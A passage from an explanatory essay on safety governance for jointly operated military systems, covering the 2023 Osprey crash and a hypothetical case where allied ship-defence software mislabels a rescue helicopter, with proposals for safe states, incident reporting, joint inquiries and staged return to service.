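The next day, Japan asked the United States not to fly Ospreys in Japan, except for search and rescue, until it had confirmed they were safe. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *鹿児島県屋久島沖における米軍オスプレイの事故について* (2024), a timeline of the response, records that the Air Force version stopped flying. The American side said it was operating the Ospreys based in Japan after careful maintenance and safety checks. Japan suspended its own Osprey flights but could only ask the United States to do the same.

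On 6 December, after early evidence that a part had failed, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command stood down the command's Ospreys. The US Navy's aviation command then grounded all American Ospreys, according to Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC to Resume CV-22 Flight Operations* (2024).

Japanese officials held weekly video meetings with the American experts responsible for the design. Japanese pilots, mechanics and engineers also discussed the findings with them directly. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *オスプレイの運用再開に向けた確認作業と運用停止措置の解除* (2024) describes the exchange of technical information as unprecedented. The ministry made its own assessment and judged the American analysis and safety measures reasonable.

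The Americans had told the ministry that US law restricted publication until the accident report came out, so the ministry could not tell the public everything it had learned. SpaceWar reported that Okinawa's governor, Denny Tamaki, expressed "extreme anger" that residents heard about the return to flight before anyone had explained it to them. A government that receives secret findings from a partner may be confident in its decision but unable to persuade its citizens.

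The US Navy's aviation command lifted the Osprey grounding on 8 March 2024. Each aircraft in Japan could fly again from 14 March once its maintenance was complete, and Japan's own Ospreys started with flights near their airfields, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *日本国内のオスプレイの段階的な運用再開について* (2024). Crews received new procedures, and mechanics more frequently checked the sensors that could warn of a failure.

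When the Japanese ministry said the cause was known, it meant that the failed part had been identified. Investigators were still trying to find out why it failed, according to The Aviationist (2024). Returning to flight at that point can be reasonable if crews can detect the problem early, but governments should explain that they are managing a risk whose cause they don't fully understand.

The US Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, signed on 30 May, attributes the Osprey crash to a gearbox failure, probably starting with a cracked gear, and to the pilot's decisions to keep flying. After the third of five early warnings, the rules called for landing as soon as practical but left the aircraft commander free to continue. The board also found that the Osprey programme office had not adequately told the military services about risks in the gearbox.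 A joint programme needs a clear duty to tell every partner about known weaknesses, since even one country's programme office can fail to inform its own services.

In November 2024 another Osprey gearbox failed, this time in New Mexico, though nobody was hurt, according to Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC releases CV-22B Accident Investigation Board report* (2026). The report traced the failure to the gearbox's lower input, while the 2023 failure began in its high-speed section. Measures against one weakness may not protect against another, though the 2024 failure does not show that the return to flight was wrong.

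### A wrong launch from B's ship

Suppose all three navies use version 6 of the ship-defence software. On a hazy morning in the strait, B's system is in veto mode. It labels a rescue helicopter as a drone and fires while the operator is checking another target. The interceptor explodes near the helicopter, and the pilot lands with two injured crew members.

B's captain first has to put the system into a safe state, the least dangerous condition it can be in after something has gone wrong. For many machines, that means switching them off, but switching off the defences of a ship that may come under attack could get the crew killed.

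The U.S. Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or request more operator input if it cannot stay within its commander's limits. This rule works for a single shot, but the captain also has to choose a mode for the rest of the day.

A made-up calculation shows how the choice depends on the threat. Suppose one crewed aircraft passes each day in haze, the system mislabels 3 in 100, and each wrong shot in veto mode kills four people. In approval mode, operators catch nine in ten wrong labels. An attack hits the ship 10 per cent of the time in veto mode, 25 per cent in approval mode and 50 per cent with the system off, and each hit kills 20 people. The table gives the expected deaths over 100 days.

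| State | No attacks | 2 attacks | 20 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto mode | 12 | 16 | 52 |
| Approval mode | 1.2 | 11.2 | 101.2 |
| Switched off | 0 | 20 | 200 |

Switching off is best if nobody attacks, approval mode is best with two attacks, and veto mode is best with 20. No captain would have such exact figures. The totals also treat a rescue crew and the ship's own sailors as interchangeable, which many people would reject. The law may forbid veto mode once B knows about the fault. B may also have better options, such as leaving the strait or asking civilian aircraft to stay away.

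Under these assumptions, B's captain should require approval for every target when a few attacks are expected. The partners should choose and test these safe states before the system enters service, because a crew under attack will have no time to design one.

### Who may order a stop

Any operator should be able to stop a launch at once, without asking permission. The captain should choose the safe state for the ship, since the captain knows whether an attack is coming. B's naval command can then suspend veto mode across its fleet, except on ships under attack.

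A and C have to make their own decisions. A already requires approval, so it could keep operating and warn its operators about helicopters in haze. C waives approval for targets labelled as drones, so it should require approval for every target until it knows more. Both should stop accepting drone labels from B's ships in haze.

The design authority should tell all three navies which version is affected and recommend a safe state, but it should not be able to switch off their systems remotely. An enemy who gained control of such a switch could disarm three fleets at once. B might also fear that A would use it to impose A's doctrine. Turning veto mode back on should require a more senior officer than turning it off, except when a ship is under attack.

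### Telling the other partners

B can send A and C a useful warning before it knows the cause. Within an hour, it could report the software version, the mode, the weather, what the system fired at and what B has done to make its ships safe. It could send the relevant images and records within a day and an early assessment within a week. These periods are only examples. Airbus sent operators an alert on 19 May, ten days after the A400M crash, and flight-recorder findings on 2 June, according to its *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators*.

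A long delay could be fatal. If B waited 90 days and C's ship met one crewed aircraft a day in haze, the system would mislabel about 2.7 of the 90 aircraft, and any of these errors could lead to a launch.

NATO's existing rules cover only part of this. STANAG 3531, *Safety Investigation and Reporting of Accidents/Incidents Involving Military Aircraft, Missiles, and/or UAVs* (2013), is meant for accidents that involve the people, equipment or property of two or more countries. A wrong label that A's operator catches would probably not qualify, so the partners need their own rule for it.

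B may hesitate to report quickly because an enemy who learned that B's ships were in approval mode could plan a mass attack. This risk justifies using a secure channel and delaying the public announcement, but not withholding the information from A and C.

### Preserving the records

B's crew should save the sensor images, the labels and confidence scores, the settings, what the operator's screen showed and every command, with accurate times for each. They should also keep an exact copy of version 6 and a record of any messages from other ships. A and C should preserve their records from the same period if they were sharing data with B.

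With learned software, investigators can feed the recorded images back into the same model and see whether it repeats the mistake. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the type of helicopter in the images. This is impossible if the ship saved only the final label or if developers have replaced the model.

Investigators should work on copies of recordings. After a US Marine Corps Osprey crashed in Norway in 2022, Norwegian investigators accidentally recorded over part of the crew's video while viewing it, according to the Naval Safety Command's *Safety Investigations with Foreign Partners*. At the time, the two countries were arguing over who should have access to the evidence.

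### A joint inquiry

According to the Naval Safety Command's paper, which gives the American side, STANAG 3531 lets a country investigate independently if it asks to and provides for a coordination committee to help settle disagreements. The Norwegian authority treated the standard as more of a suggestion and at first kept the American investigators away from the crash site. The paper adds that countries have even less guidance for accidents at sea, so three navies would have little to build on.

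Partners can cooperate on accident investigations. After a Greek F-16 crashed at a Spanish air base in 2015, Greece chaired an investigation with members from France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, according to the Groupe d'enquête de sécurité's *Rapport d'enquête de sécurité*. All the members approved the final report. In the Tornado case, the British and American investigations ran in parallel and shared information openly, and the British board had access to statements from American witnesses.

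In the helicopter case, B could chair a joint inquiry because it operated the ship, and A and C would each have full members. The developers and the design authority should supply evidence and advice but have no vote, since the inquiry may find that they made mistakes. The members would try to agree on the facts, such as when the system displayed its alert and what the operator was doing. Each country could then add its own view of whether veto mode was acceptable, so that an old dispute over doctrine would not delay the repair.

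### Protecting witnesses

B's operator may know why nobody stopped the launch but may stay silent if an honest answer could lead to a trial. Many countries therefore separate investigations meant to prevent accidents from those used to decide punishment, but their rules for separating the two differ.

After the 2023 Osprey crash, the US Air Force set up two boards, according to Air Force Special Operations Command's *CV-22 Mishap Investigation Update*. One conducted a safety investigation for internal use, and the other wrote a report for wider release and preserved evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action. US law bars courts from using the second board's opinion about the cause as evidence in civil or criminal cases arising from the accident.

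In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1420* advises inquiry panels to avoid explicitly attributing blame. In Australia, a coroner's investigation can combine safety and criminal questions. After another Marine Corps Osprey crashed there in 2023, a coroner initially took control of the site and sought interviews with American personnel, according to the Naval Safety Command. The coroner gave up control after the federal government cited a law on visiting forces.

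These differences could stop the partners from sharing evidence. If B promises its operator that a statement will be used only for safety, then gives the statement to C, where a court can order its release, B's next witness may refuse to speak. The Pentagon already withholds privileged safety information from foreign countries unless they have made very strict agreements.

Protection may also keep the injured crew and their families from learning who was responsible, and a government could hide misconduct by calling the evidence confidential. A sensible compromise is to protect what witnesses tell the safety inquiry, but not the ship's logs or the physical evidence. Police or military prosecutors could use the unprotected evidence and conduct their own interviews with the witnesses, who would have the usual legal rights. The partners should ask their lawyers whether each country's courts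 would respect this arrangement before promising it.

### Correction and return to service

Suppose the inquiry tests version 6 on 40 images of the same type of helicopter in haze, and version 6 labels 12 of them as drones. The training data contained no images of that type. The inquiry also finds that the screen gave B's operator only 5 seconds to judge the target. Retraining would address the first problem, but B would still need earlier alerts or more operators, because the next wrong label may involve a different aircraft.

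The developers add images of the helicopter and send version 7 through the partners' usual release procedure. C adds the helicopter to its hidden test images. Testers would also need 300 faultless passes by this type of helicopter in haze to support the usual bound of about 1 per cent.

B could return the system to service in stages, as Japan did with the Osprey. Its ships would run version 7 with the launcher disabled, then in approval mode, then in veto mode in clear weather. They would use veto mode in haze only after the new test passes. If an attack seemed likely, B might have to shorten the early stages, and its government should then record which tests it skipped and why.

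A and C would decide separately when to lift their restrictions. C might reasonably wait longer than A, because C's rule depends more on the drone label. All three should also agree on what would make them stop again. For example, one more launch at a crewed aircraft could end veto mode at once, while several wrong labels without a launch could trigger a review.
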